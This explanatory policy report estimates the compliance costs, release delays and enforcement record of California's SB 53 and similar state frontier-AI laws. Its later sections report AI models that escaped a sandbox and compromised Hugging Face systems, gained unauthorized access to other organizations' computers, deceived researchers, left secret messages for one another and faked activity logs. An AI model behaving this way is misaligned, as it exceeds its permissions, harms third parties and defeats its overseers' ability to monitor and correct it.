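Cost estimates are much larger for laws that regulate ordinary businesses. California commissioned economists to estimate the cost of new privacy rules, and they calculated that a risk assessment would take each company 120 hours at an average of $56.40 an hour, or $6,768. Complying with the rules on automated decisions would take 240 to 360 hours of a programmer's time, or about $22,000 to $33,000. The totals reach hundreds of millions of dollars a year because the rules could cover up to 52,326 businesses. SB 53 covers a handful of companies, so applying such a total to it would greatly exaggerate its cost. The cost per company is probably too low for SB 53, though, because specialists in frontier AI are paid far more than $56.40 an hour and assess much harder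 questions.

Estimates for another California bill, AB 1018, have the same defect. *The hidden price tag of California's AI oversight bill* (Rinehart, 2025) again used language models and estimated a cost of $2 million to $6 million per company over ten years. That bill would have regulated automated systems that make consequential decisions about people, and was so broad that a state agency warned it might cover Excel workbooks. A company's costs would depend on how many such systems it used, which has little to do with whether it trains a frontier model. CCIA has also published an article headlined "$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws", but that figure concerns state AI laws in general and isn't an estimate of the cost of the three frontier acts.

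Even official estimates made for the law in question can be badly wrong. Rinehart cites a 2018 review in which the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, examined 200 federal estimates of paperwork burden. One was too low by as much as $270 million, and another was too high by more than 12 million hours.

### Ten staff at $500,000 each

Nobody has measured the cost of complying with these laws, but we can make a deliberately high estimate. If a large developer employed ten people full time on compliance, at $500,000 each per year including benefits and overheads, it would spend $5 million a year. Ten people is about seven times the staff implied by the highest of Rinehart's first-year estimates for New York.

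A compliance cost of $5 million is 1 percent of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue and 0.01 percent for one with $50 billion. It is also five times California's maximum penalty for a single violation. Ignoring the laws would still be risky, even for a company that cared only about fines, because each missing document could count as a separate violation, and New York and Illinois can charge more for repeat offenses.

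The number of staff could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction:

| Full-time staff | Cost per year | Share of $500 million revenue | Share of $50 billion revenue | Compared with a $1 million penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500,000 | 0.1% | 0.001% | half |
| 10 | $5 million | 1% | 0.01% | 5 times |
| 100 | $50 million | 10% | 0.1% | 50 times |

The cost in the bottom row would hurt the smaller company badly. But it's hard to see how reports, summaries and an annual review could occupy 100 people. That many staff would have to include the researchers who test models for dangerous capabilities and the engineers who protect the weights. The acts require a company to describe that work and keep its promises about it, but don't set a minimum amount of it. Anyone quoting a very high compliance cost should say whether it includes the safety work itself.

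Outside bills would add to the staff cost. If New York and Illinois each charged $500,000, the audit cost $1 million and outside lawyers cost another $500,000, the company with ten people on compliance would pay $7.5 million in total, including staff. That is 1.5 percent of $500 million in revenue, or 0.015 percent of $50 billion. These prices are invented, but they would have to be far too low for the total to matter to a company with $50 billion in revenue.

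### How much of the cost is additional

The $5 million is the total cost of compliance work, including any the developer would have done without the law. If eight of the ten employees would have been writing safety policies and system cards anyway, the law adds only $1 million.

Established developers probably already do much of what the state laws require. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, found that the more demanding state bills had failed while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it wrote that the bill would formalize practices it already followed, and that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had adopted similar approaches. Anthropic wanted the bill to pass, so it had a motive to make compliance sound easy. But its safety policy and system cards were public before the law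 existed, which makes its claim easier to believe than most forecasts.

Compliance adds some cost even for Anthropic. The company already had its Responsible Scaling Policy, which explains how it evaluates and limits risks as its models improve, but it published a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet SB 53's requirements. Writing that document took staff time, and lawyers presumably read it more carefully than a voluntary policy because breaking it can lead to a penalty. The quarterly summaries of risks from internal use are also new work.

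The additional cost could also rise without any change in the law. In its letter supporting SB 53, Anthropic warned that without the law, competition might push companies to cut back their safety and disclosure programs. If a developer under that pressure would have cut its team from ten people to four, SB 53 now costs it the $3 million a year it would have saved on the other six, even though all ten are doing the same jobs as before.

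Automation could lower compliance costs. *Automated Compliance* (2026), from the Institute for Law & AI, argues that AI progress will make some compliance tasks cheaper, and proposes that legislators delay certain rules until AI can largely automate compliance with them. None of the three state acts includes such a delay. Still, an AI developer is better placed than most companies to have a model draft its quarterly summary, though it would be unwise to let the model decide without supervision what the state needs to know about it.

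### Who feels a fixed cost most

Writing a safety framework takes about as long for a company with ten customers as for one with ten million, and costs like this weigh more heavily on smaller companies. *SB 53 FAQs* describes critics' worry that differing state rules will raise compliance costs beyond what small developers can afford, driving them out of business and leaving today's leading companies with less competition. According to the FAQs, however, SB 53 targets only companies worth billions of dollars, which can easily pay.

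That reply is mostly right, but it leaves out frontier developers below the revenue threshold, which still have the lighter duties. If those duties took half of one employee's time, they would cost $250,000 a year, or 0.25 percent of a $100 million training run. That is unlikely to deter an investor willing to fund the training run.

Most startups train nothing near the threshold and have no duties under these acts. Those that adapt another company's frontier model might worry that the original training run counts toward their own total. New York's definition of a frontier developer suggests that it doesn't, because it refers to the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use". But the threshold is fixed while computing gets cheaper, so smaller companies will gradually become able to afford training runs that reach it unless legislators raise it.

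Companies just above the revenue line have a stronger complaint. A frontier developer whose revenue rises from $499 million to $501 million takes on all the heavier duties the following year. If these cost $5 million, they would cost more than twice the $2 million in added revenue. Revenue isn't profit, and a company of this size may be losing money on every model. A competitor with $50 billion in revenue would pay the same $5 million, which is 0.01 percent of its revenue. This is the best argument that the laws protect incumbents. Even so, a growing company is unlikely to turn away customers to avoid a cost of 1 percent of revenue. An earlier version of SB 53 set the line at $100 million, where the same $5 million would have been 5 percent of revenue.

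A large corporation new to AI could also face the full cost, since its affiliates' revenue counts toward the revenue threshold and it would have no existing framework to reuse. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) cautioned against thresholds based on company size, partly because they might catch established companies only exploring AI. The 10^26 threshold removes much of that problem, because companies exploring AI rarely do a $100 million training run.

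The industry's position doesn't fit the incumbent-protection argument very well. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* reports that Meta, OpenAI, Google and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in startups, warned that state AI laws of any sort would burden companies too much. If the laws mainly shielded the largest developers from competition, those developers would probably be keener on them. This is weak evidence, since the warnings covered dozens of laws besides the frontier acts. The trade groups' letter on SB 53 is stronger evidence. The groups objected that the bill focused on large developers and overlooked small ones with powerful models, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek. Extending the heavier duties to small developers, as that argument implies, would have raised entrants' costs.

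Open-weight developers let anyone download and modify their models, so they can't monitor or withdraw every copy. CCIA warned that New York's 2025 bill would expose them to lawsuits over how other people use their models and force many projects to shut down or leave the state. The amended act dropped the ban on unreasonably risky releases that had caused much of this concern, and it lets large developers argue that somebody else was responsible for a harm. It also exempts accredited New York colleges and universities doing academic AI research.

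Some uncertainty remains about modified copies. Developers must report incidents "pertaining to" their frontier models, and the trade groups asked California to state that this excluded models substantially changed by unrelated parties. Without such a clause, an open-weight developer may need a lawyer to decide whether it must report an incident on someone else's server. It doesn't have to look for incidents, though, because the deadlines start only when it learns of one. Governor Hochul also said in her signing memo, quoted by Burgher Gray, that developers "may describe limitations on their knowledge" when third parties have modified a model.

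## Whether the duties delay training runs or releases

A developer that spends little on compliance can still face a long delay, because one unfinished document can hold up a launch. The transparency report is the most likely to cause this, since every new or substantially modified frontier model must have one by its release date.

### When a report adds days

Suppose a developer finishes training a model and needs three weeks to write the report. If safety testing takes six weeks and the writers start on the same day as the testers, they finish halfway through the tests and the report adds nothing. If testing takes only two weeks, the model waits one more week for the report. As long as both jobs start together:

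*delay = report time − testing time, or zero if testing takes longer*

This slightly understates the delay, because a large developer has to summarize the results of its risk assessments and can't do that until it has them. Suppose two and a half weeks of the writing cover things the company knows early, such as the model's intended uses, and the last half week covers the results and a final check by lawyers. In the six-week case, the report now adds half a week, unless the company needs those days for something else anyway. In the two-week case, it still adds one week.

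Some of the waiting would happen without the law, because established developers were already writing system cards. Suppose the card, written alongside testing, takes two weeks without the law and three with it. If testing takes two weeks, the card would have been ready on time, so the law causes the whole one-week wait. If testing takes one week, the company would have waited a week anyway and now waits two, so the law again adds one week. A law that adds a week of writing can therefore delay a single release by at most a week.

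When a developer releases models often, one report may have to wait for another. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on February 5, 2026 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 twelve days later. If one team needed three weeks per report and started the Sonnet report only after finishing the Opus report on February 5, it would have finished on February 26, nine days after Sonnet's release. Either Anthropic's staff worked on both reports at once or they needed much less than three weeks per report.

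### Release intervals before and after January 1, 2026

If SB 53 slowed developers a lot, new models should have come out less often after it took effect. The table covers January 2025 to May 2026 and counts OpenAI's numbered GPT models and Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models. It leaves out smaller versions, OpenAI's o-series reasoning models, and Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic did not release to the public. Models that came out on the same day count as one release.

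| Release | Date | Days since the developer's previous release |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 27, 2025 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | April 14, 2025 | 46 |
| GPT-5 | August 7, 2025 | 115 |
| GPT-5.1 | November 12, 2025 | 97 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 11, 2025 | 29 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 5, 2026 | 56 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 5, 2026 | 28 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 23, 2026 | 49 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 24, 2025 | – |
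| Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | May 22, 2025 | 87 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 5, 2025 | 75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 29, 2025 | 55 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 24, 2025 | 56 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 5, 2026 | 73 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | February 17, 2026 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 16, 2026 | 58 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 28, 2026 | 42 |

Each interval belongs to the year in which it ended, which gives eight for 2025 and seven for 2026:

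*2025: (46 + 115 + 97 + 29 + 87 + 75 + 55 + 56) ÷ 8 = 560 ÷ 8 = 70 days*

*2026: (56 + 28 + 49 + 73 + 12 + 58 + 42) ÷ 7 = 318 ÷ 7 = 45 days*

The average gap shrank by about 25 days, or 35 percent. It fell from 72 to 44 days at OpenAI and from 68 to 46 at Anthropic, so the decline isn't due to one company alone.

The size of the drop depends on what counts as a release. Adding OpenAI's o3 (April 16, 2025) and Claude Haiku 4.5 (October 15, 2025) would cut the 2025 average to 56 days, still longer than the 2026 average. Counting every small or specialized model in both years could give a different result.

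The averages also cover only two developers. Google seems to have sped up as well. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and Gemini 3 Pro about eight months later, in November. Gemini 3.1 Pro was out by late April 2026, at most five months after that. The comparison does not cover 2026 models from Meta, which released Llama 4 in April 2025, or from xAI, which released Grok 3 in February 2025 and Grok 4 that July.

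Developers had three months to prepare for SB 53 after Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and some of that work may have slowed releases listed in the table as "before". Splitting the intervals at the signing date instead makes little difference. The five intervals that ended by that date average 76 days, and the ten that ended later average 50 days.

The comparison has only fifteen intervals, ranging from 12 to 115 days. If we treat them as independent, a 95 percent confidence interval for the change in the average gap runs from a fall of about 52 days to a rise of about 3. A comparison this small would have a good chance of detecting an effect only if SB 53 had lengthened the average gap by at least roughly five weeks. It would miss a delay of a few days per model, which the example of the three-week report suggests.

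The intervals between releases are also a poor way to detect a constant delay. If SB 53 made every model one week late, only the gap spanning January 1, 2026 would grow, because all later releases would shift by the same amount. That gap was 56 days at OpenAI and 73 at Anthropic, compared with 2025 averages of 72 and 68, so neither looks unusual. But a single interval per company can't rule out a one-week delay, and a company that rushed out a model in December to avoid the new rules would also have lengthened that gap.

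The best remedy would be a control group of similar companies that the law doesn't cover, but there isn't a good one. SB 53 applies to all the leading American developers, smaller companies build different kinds of models, and Chinese developers have been working under American restrictions on chip exports.

### Faster progress in the same months

AI progress may have sped up around the time SB 53 took effect. In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own codebase. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, before the later stages of training, so lower is better. Cotra and Denain (2026) of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* and found a break in February 2026. Loss fell by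 about 0.022 a year before the break and about 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. If the logarithms are natural, perplexity fell by about 2 percent a year before and 14 percent a year after.

The break came about a month after SB 53 took effect, but that timing doesn't show that a transparency law made models improve faster. Shorter release intervals don't rule out a delay from the law either, because a company whose models are improving quickly has more to release, which could hide the delay. Without SB 53, the average release interval in 2026 might have been 43 days instead of 45.

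It is unclear how much of the shortening in the interval is due to faster progress. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) argued that the break mostly reflects OpenAI fixing its own problems. In gw's account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied all the research it had accumulated in that time to a model codenamed Spud, which it released as GPT-5.5. That is plausible for OpenAI, but it wouldn't explain why Anthropic's intervals shrank almost as much.

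The sevenfold figure also describes only one part of training, and AI kept advancing while pretraining loss improved slowly. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own loss curve in reply to OpenAI's. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noticed that GPT-5.2 was far more capable than GPT-4, which was almost three years older, but scored little better on pretraining loss. Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from the later stages.

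Mowshowitz also relayed a concern that the figures may not correct for a change in how OpenAI's models divide text into units, and noted that the text sample was small. Another METR note, from December 5, addressed why two other measures of capability, ECI and MCI, show no such break. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use longer outputs. If ECI and MCI are the better guides, progress was fast but didn't suddenly accelerate in early 2026, and that progress hides less of any delay than the sevenfold figure suggests.

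### Delays with a stated cause

OpenAI's releases slowed later in 2026. After GPT-5.5 in April, it released GPT-5.6, then GPT-6 in September and GPT-6.2 in November. The three gaps between these releases averaged 64 to 74 days, depending on the exact date in November, so OpenAI returned to roughly its 2025 pace. SB 53 applied all year, so it doesn't by itself explain why the second half was slower than the first. Developers' explanations for particular delays are more informative than these averages.

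Anthropic was the first to hold a model back. On April 7, under Project Glasswing, it gave Claude Mythos Preview to 11 companies and organizations so they could find and fix flaws before attackers did. It kept the model from the public because of its ability to find software vulnerabilities. Two weeks later, Mozilla announced that it had used the model to find and patch 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox. In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public with safeguards against misuse. Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that an Anthropic product head called that launch "deliberately more conservative".

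Limiting the model's release to 11 organizations would have been a poor way for Anthropic to avoid SB 53's transparency report. Partners who search their own software for flaws are using the model rather than evaluating it, so giving them access probably counts as deployment. If so, the report was due in April, as it would have been for a public release.

*The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Trump administration asked OpenAI in June to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, which was a federal request rather than a state requirement. In July OpenAI disclosed that it had paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after staff saw failures that its existing tests had missed (OpenAI, *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, 2026). The company wrote new tests, added monitoring and then restored limited access.

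The same month, OpenAI models under test escaped their sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain them, and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in another model, Astra, which had played no part in the Hugging Face incident. The company slowed Astra's development until suitable safeguards were in place. It launched GPT-6 Astra in early September, but outsiders can't calculate how late the model was because OpenAI hadn't published a planned release date.

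The clearest case of a cancelled release is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to launch in October. On September 28 the company confirmed that it would not release the model (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). According to press reports summarized in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* (Gangwar, 2026), the model hadn't followed instructions in internal tests, had tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and had acted beyond the scope of its tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks and that the company had to balance this against unauthorized behavior. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) described the decision as a delay and as part of a wider industry push to slow down until safety measures catch up. GPT-6.2 Astra came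 out in November, so customers probably waited between a few days and two months longer for an improved Astra than OpenAI had intended.

None of the three state acts would have required OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1. Even if the model's deception had been serious enough to count as a critical safety incident, OpenAI would only have had to report it. SB 53 could have stopped the launch only indirectly, if releasing the model would have broken a commitment in OpenAI's published framework.

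These decisions fit an August Axios report, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), which said OpenAI and Anthropic were both slowing some releases or giving models to selected partners first, though neither was stopping. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protections against misuse and misalignment after release. Such work could delay a model whether or not a state required it.

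A company's stated reason for a delay may not be its real one. Calling a model too dangerous to release can make the developer look good, and it is less embarrassing than admitting that a training run went badly. Liu (2026), in *"急踩刹车"，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, reported for the business outlet Yicai that Chinese internet users raised this suspicion about OpenAI's August announcement, and noted that outsiders can hardly tell whether the stated reason is the real one.

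But this suspicion is little reason to blame state law in particular. OpenAI had warned that state AI laws were too burdensome, so if SB 53 had held up one of its flagship models, saying so would have helped its argument. It instead cited a security incident, test results and its own rules. Short delays are harder to rule out. If a launch slipped from Tuesday to Friday because lawyers were still checking a report, it would not make the news, and the company might not tell anyone why.

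### Training runs

Release dates alone don't show whether training was delayed, because a developer can postpone or shrink a run without changing when it releases its next model. For two weeks in August, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment while staff strengthened training environments and extended monitoring. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also reports that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on August 18, while the company ran smaller ones to check the model's behavior. Many other jobs involving Astra remained paused until engineers could move them to more secure systems.

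Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described the pause as the first time OpenAI had halted aspects of development over safety. According to Liu, chief executive Sam Altman still expected new models soon but said the pause would affect later releases. The intervals between releases would therefore not show this delay for months, which suggests that one cannot infer from steady launches that training is proceeding at full speed.

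OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that monitoring alone uses about 20 percent as much computing power as running the models being monitored. SB 53 does not require spending on this scale because it lets developers choose their own security measures.

The company attributed the slowdown to the Hugging Face incident and the evidence about Astra. That evidence matters because of OpenAI's internal policy on severe risks, the *Preparedness Framework*. If a model under development reaches the "Critical" level, the policy requires safeguards during development, even if OpenAI has no plans to release the model. This rule was already in the April 2025 version, five months before Newsom signed SB 53, so OpenAI committed to it without the law.

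SB 53 could still have made OpenAI more likely to keep its promise. The law penalizes companies for breaking their published frameworks, so a company that might once have quietly ignored an inconvenient rule now has a legal reason to follow it. If OpenAI would have kept training without the law, then the law caused the two-week pause, even though OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention California.

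Whether the law applied to this promise depends on which document contains it. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* explaining how its practices align with SB 53 and European rules. It described the *Preparedness Framework* as including internal practices beyond current legal requirements. The two documents overlap, but the *Frontier Governance Framework* notes that the *Preparedness Framework* may define catastrophic risk differently. If the promise about critical models appears only in the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI could argue that breaking it would not violate SB 53.

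The fine is unlikely to have been the deciding factor. Liu cites investors' figures that put OpenAI's revenue at $6.7 billion in the three months to June, or about $74 million a day. At that rate, the company takes in $1 million, California's maximum fine for one violation, in about 20 minutes. A public lawsuit for breaking a safety promise might worry it more, especially a month after its models had attacked another company's systems. But that attack gave OpenAI strong reasons to secure its training environments even without SB 53.

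Anthropic's experience suggests that SB 53 does not force companies to keep such promises. Anthropic had committed to pause training powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. In February 2026, the second month SB 53 was in force, it dropped that commitment from its Responsible Scaling Policy. It argued that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others with weaker safeguards carried on. OpenAI, under the same law, kept a rule that slowed its training, while Anthropic removed one that might have slowed its own. These choices are better evidence of how much freedom the law leaves developers than of how either company would have behaved without it.

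SB 53 could also affect the size of training runs. An established developer would gain little by shrinking one, since it already has duties under the law and could escape them only by keeping all its new models below 10^26 operations. OpenAI's published information about its pretraining suggests that it has not cut back. According to gw, the company solved its problems in early 2026 and then scaled up in several steps, possibly overlapping, with five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2. More efficient methods can also lower loss, so the loss curve doesn't prove that the runs grew, but it would be surprising if the company had cut back on pretraining because of SB 53.

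A new developer has more reason to keep its training runs small, since a single run above the threshold brings it under the act. If new developers were limiting their runs for this reason, their models' training totals would cluster just below 10^26 operations, as some firms' headcounts cluster just below the number that triggers an employment law. Few developers publish their totals, so checking for a cluster would require outside estimates, and an estimate off by a factor of two could put a model on the wrong side of the threshold.

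Moving a run to another state would achieve even less, because a company that trained its model in Texas and offered it to Californians would still need the same framework and transparency report. From 2027, a large developer that trained outside New York and Illinois could start a run before filing a disclosure statement, but it would still have to file one before deploying the model in either state.

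## Enforcement of safety frameworks and incident reports

SB 53 lets California enforce a large developer's own safety framework. Suppose a company states in its framework that it won't release a model with strong hacking abilities until outside experts have tested the safeguards. Before 2026, a company that skipped the test risked bad press. Now the state's attorney general can also seek a penalty, without proving that the model was dangerous or hurt anyone.

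If the company skips the test and then announces that it followed its framework, the announcement may be a second violation. SB 53's good-faith exception covers only statements, so a company that honestly misread its own framework might avoid a penalty for the announcement but still owe one for releasing the model without the test.

### Firmer compliance or weaker promises

A company that faces a penalty for breaking its promises can keep them more carefully or promise less. California's fine gives it little reason to do either. Suppose a company with $500 million in annual revenue has promised a safeguard that would delay a new model by two weeks. If the model would raise revenue by a tenth, the delay would cost about $1.9 million in sales. With a 10 percent chance of a $1 million fine for skipping the safeguard, the expected fine is $100,000. Even a certain fine would cost only about half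 as much as the delay. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the same delay would cost about $190 million, while the maximum fine would still be $1 million.

A lawsuit would hurt a company more than the fine, because it would bring bad publicity and could force the company to hand over internal documents. That risk gives the company a reason to check its framework carefully before a launch, but it also gives its lawyers a reason to take numbers, deadlines and the word "will" out of the next version. SB 53 allows this because developers must describe their approach, but the law doesn't set how specific they must be. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California makes in implementing the law.

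Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February 2026, while OpenAI kept its rule for "Critical" models and held back training in August. Neither company gave SB 53 as its reason, and Anthropic's argument about competitors would have been just as true without the law.

Both companies now also have a compliance document separate from their older safety policies (Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*). If courts treat only the compliance document as the framework under SB 53, a company can reduce what the state can enforce without withdrawing any public promise. Having separate documents makes little difference if courts treat both as binding.

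It's hard to tell from this evidence whether SB 53 made companies' promises weaker or stronger, because the sample is only two companies and both were revising their policies before the law existed. The split into two documents is the change most likely to be a response to the law.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The first public accusation of violating SB 53 came less than six weeks after the law took effect. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on February 5, 2026. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that the release broke OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and therefore SB 53 (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

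OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman had said the model was the first to reach the framework's "high" level for cybersecurity, which means the company considered it capable of facilitating significant cyber harm. The framework calls for safeguards against misbehavior by such models themselves, such as deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their capabilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI didn't appear to have put those safeguards in place before the release.

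OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report released with the model. Under OpenAI's reading, a model needs the extra safeguards only if it combines high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI tested GPT-5.3-Codex and found no such autonomy, and its internal Safety Advisory Group agreed. But the company acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests. The Midas Project countered that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

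OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) describes the model as suited to "long-running tasks that involve research, tool use, and complex execution". This description makes the missing definition more important, but it doesn't settle the dispute, because a model can handle long tasks for a coder and still fall short of the level of autonomy OpenAI had in mind. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and found them unambiguous.

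OpenAI could have avoided the argument by adding the condition about autonomy to its framework before the launch and publishing the change afterwards. This would have delayed the model by at most the time needed to draft a paragraph. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, made much the same point. He called the alleged violation embarrassing because the law lets a company choose its own plan and change it, as long as the company doesn't break the plan or lie about it.

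If the Midas Project is right, the release could have exposed OpenAI to a penalty for breaking its framework, even if it acted in good faith. OpenAI had not yet published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, so the *Preparedness Framework* was most likely the document that SB 53 required it to follow. In the reply that Nolan reports, OpenAI disputed what the framework meant but did not argue that the framework fell outside the law. Vague wording still protects a company, because the state would have to persuade a court to adopt the stricter reading.

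The attorney general's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing California's AI laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation. Ten months later, the office had not announced any action on the allegation.

### Enforcement so far

California had not announced a penalty under SB 53 by early December 2026, and New York's and Illinois's acts are not yet in force. The table includes the one private lawsuit and California's actions under other laws because these have been far more aggressive than anything under SB 53.

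| Date in 2026 | Who acted | Action | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | The Midas Project | Accused OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex | SB 53 |
| By August 10 | Cal OES | Briefed developers on their reporting duties | SB 53 |
| August | Attorney general | Announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident | California law, with no statute named |
| Late September | Attorney general | Served a subpoena on OpenAI | The same investigation |
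| November 12 | Four nonprofits | Sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies | Unfair competition law |
| November 16 | Attorney general | Sued OpenAI | Unfair competition and public nuisance law |

When Attorney General Rob Bonta announced the subpoena, his office was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). At about the same time, Bonta said the office was "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, *Rob Bonta*, TheWrap, 2026). Some of that scrutiny may concern SB 53, but no result has become public.

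California sued OpenAI on November 16, according to ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026). The lawsuit is the state's most serious action against a frontier developer. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous without proper oversight, misled the public about its safeguards and failed to follow its own internal policies. It also alleges that OpenAI obstructed the investigation by answering subpoenas with little more than public material, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. These are one side's claims in a case that is only weeks old.

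Breaking one's own safety policies and misleading people about them are close to what SB 53 prohibits, but the complaint's caption cites only the older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. SB 53 could still come into the case, because California's unfair competition law also covers business practices that break other laws. The state most likely relied on the older laws because it wants an injunction, a court order that could change how OpenAI develops its models, and SB 53's penalty section offers only fines.

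The nonprofits want an injunction too, as the title of Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) indicates. They could not have sued for SB 53's penalties because only the attorney general may seek them.

Lack of staff doesn't fully explain why there have been no SB 53 cases. Legislative analysts expected an enforcement budget that would pay for perhaps one or two lawyers, but the complaint against OpenAI lists eight besides Bonta. The state can evidently find lawyers for a case it considers important enough, though few are likely to be free to check routine paperwork.

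### How many incidents Cal OES has heard about

Cal OES runs an online portal where developers and members of the public can confidentially report critical safety incidents. Large developers also use it to submit their summaries of risks from internal use, as Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* explains. The office has not disclosed how many reports or summaries it has received.

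At a hearing on August 10, 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, asked whether any reports had come in through the portal. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, said the office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on their recent incidents, but he gave no number (CalMatters transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026). Bauer-Kahan said at the same hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

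CalMatters (2025) noted that the contents of incident reports are exempt from public records requests and that legislators and the governor may receive redacted versions. The text of the act reproduced by Counsel Stack also exempts employees' reports and internal-use summaries. It allows the state to share incident reports with the federal government after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets and security. Cal OES must publish anonymized totals every year from 2027. Until then, if the office has received no reports, the public can't tell whether no incidents qualified or developers are ignoring the requirement.

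Nobody has published the staff time that a report takes either. The required contents are short, so two people might each spend a day writing and checking one. At $500,000 per employee per year, those 16 hours would cost $4,000. Investigating an incident takes much longer. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its own test logs and found three cases of unauthorized access. OpenAI hired outside specialists to help review what its representative at the hearing called billions of agent actions. Both investigations went ahead even though Cal OES did not regard OpenAI's case as reportable, so little of their cost can be attributed to SB 53.

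### Why the 2026 cases did not count

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that their AI systems had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' computers during training or testing, without any human directing them to do so. Snow told the legislature that OpenAI's case did not meet SB 53's threshold and that the public knew about the incidents because the companies had volunteered the information.

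Snow didn't explain which part of the definition OpenAI's case didn't meet, but three of the act's four categories don't seem to fit. Nobody stole a model's weights, the harm was far from catastrophic, and the loss of control apparently injured nobody. The loss-of-control category requires only one injury, although Bauer-Kahan told the hearing that a loss of control would have to threaten 50 people or $1 billion in damage, which is the test for catastrophic risk.

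It is less clear whether the incident falls under the remaining category, deception of the developer. According to Mission Local, METR found that OpenAI's agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. OpenAI was testing cybersecurity skills, so the exclusion for tests designed to elicit deception may not apply. Whether the deception materially increased catastrophic risk is a matter of judgment, and Cal OES evidently decided that it did not.

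According to the California Legislature's floor analysis, amendments in September 2025 limited some kinds of critical safety incident to those that actually cause harm. Kyla Guru, a cyber threats policy manager at Anthropic, told the hearing that one of the models in Anthropic's cases was not a frontier model and suggested reconsidering the computing threshold.

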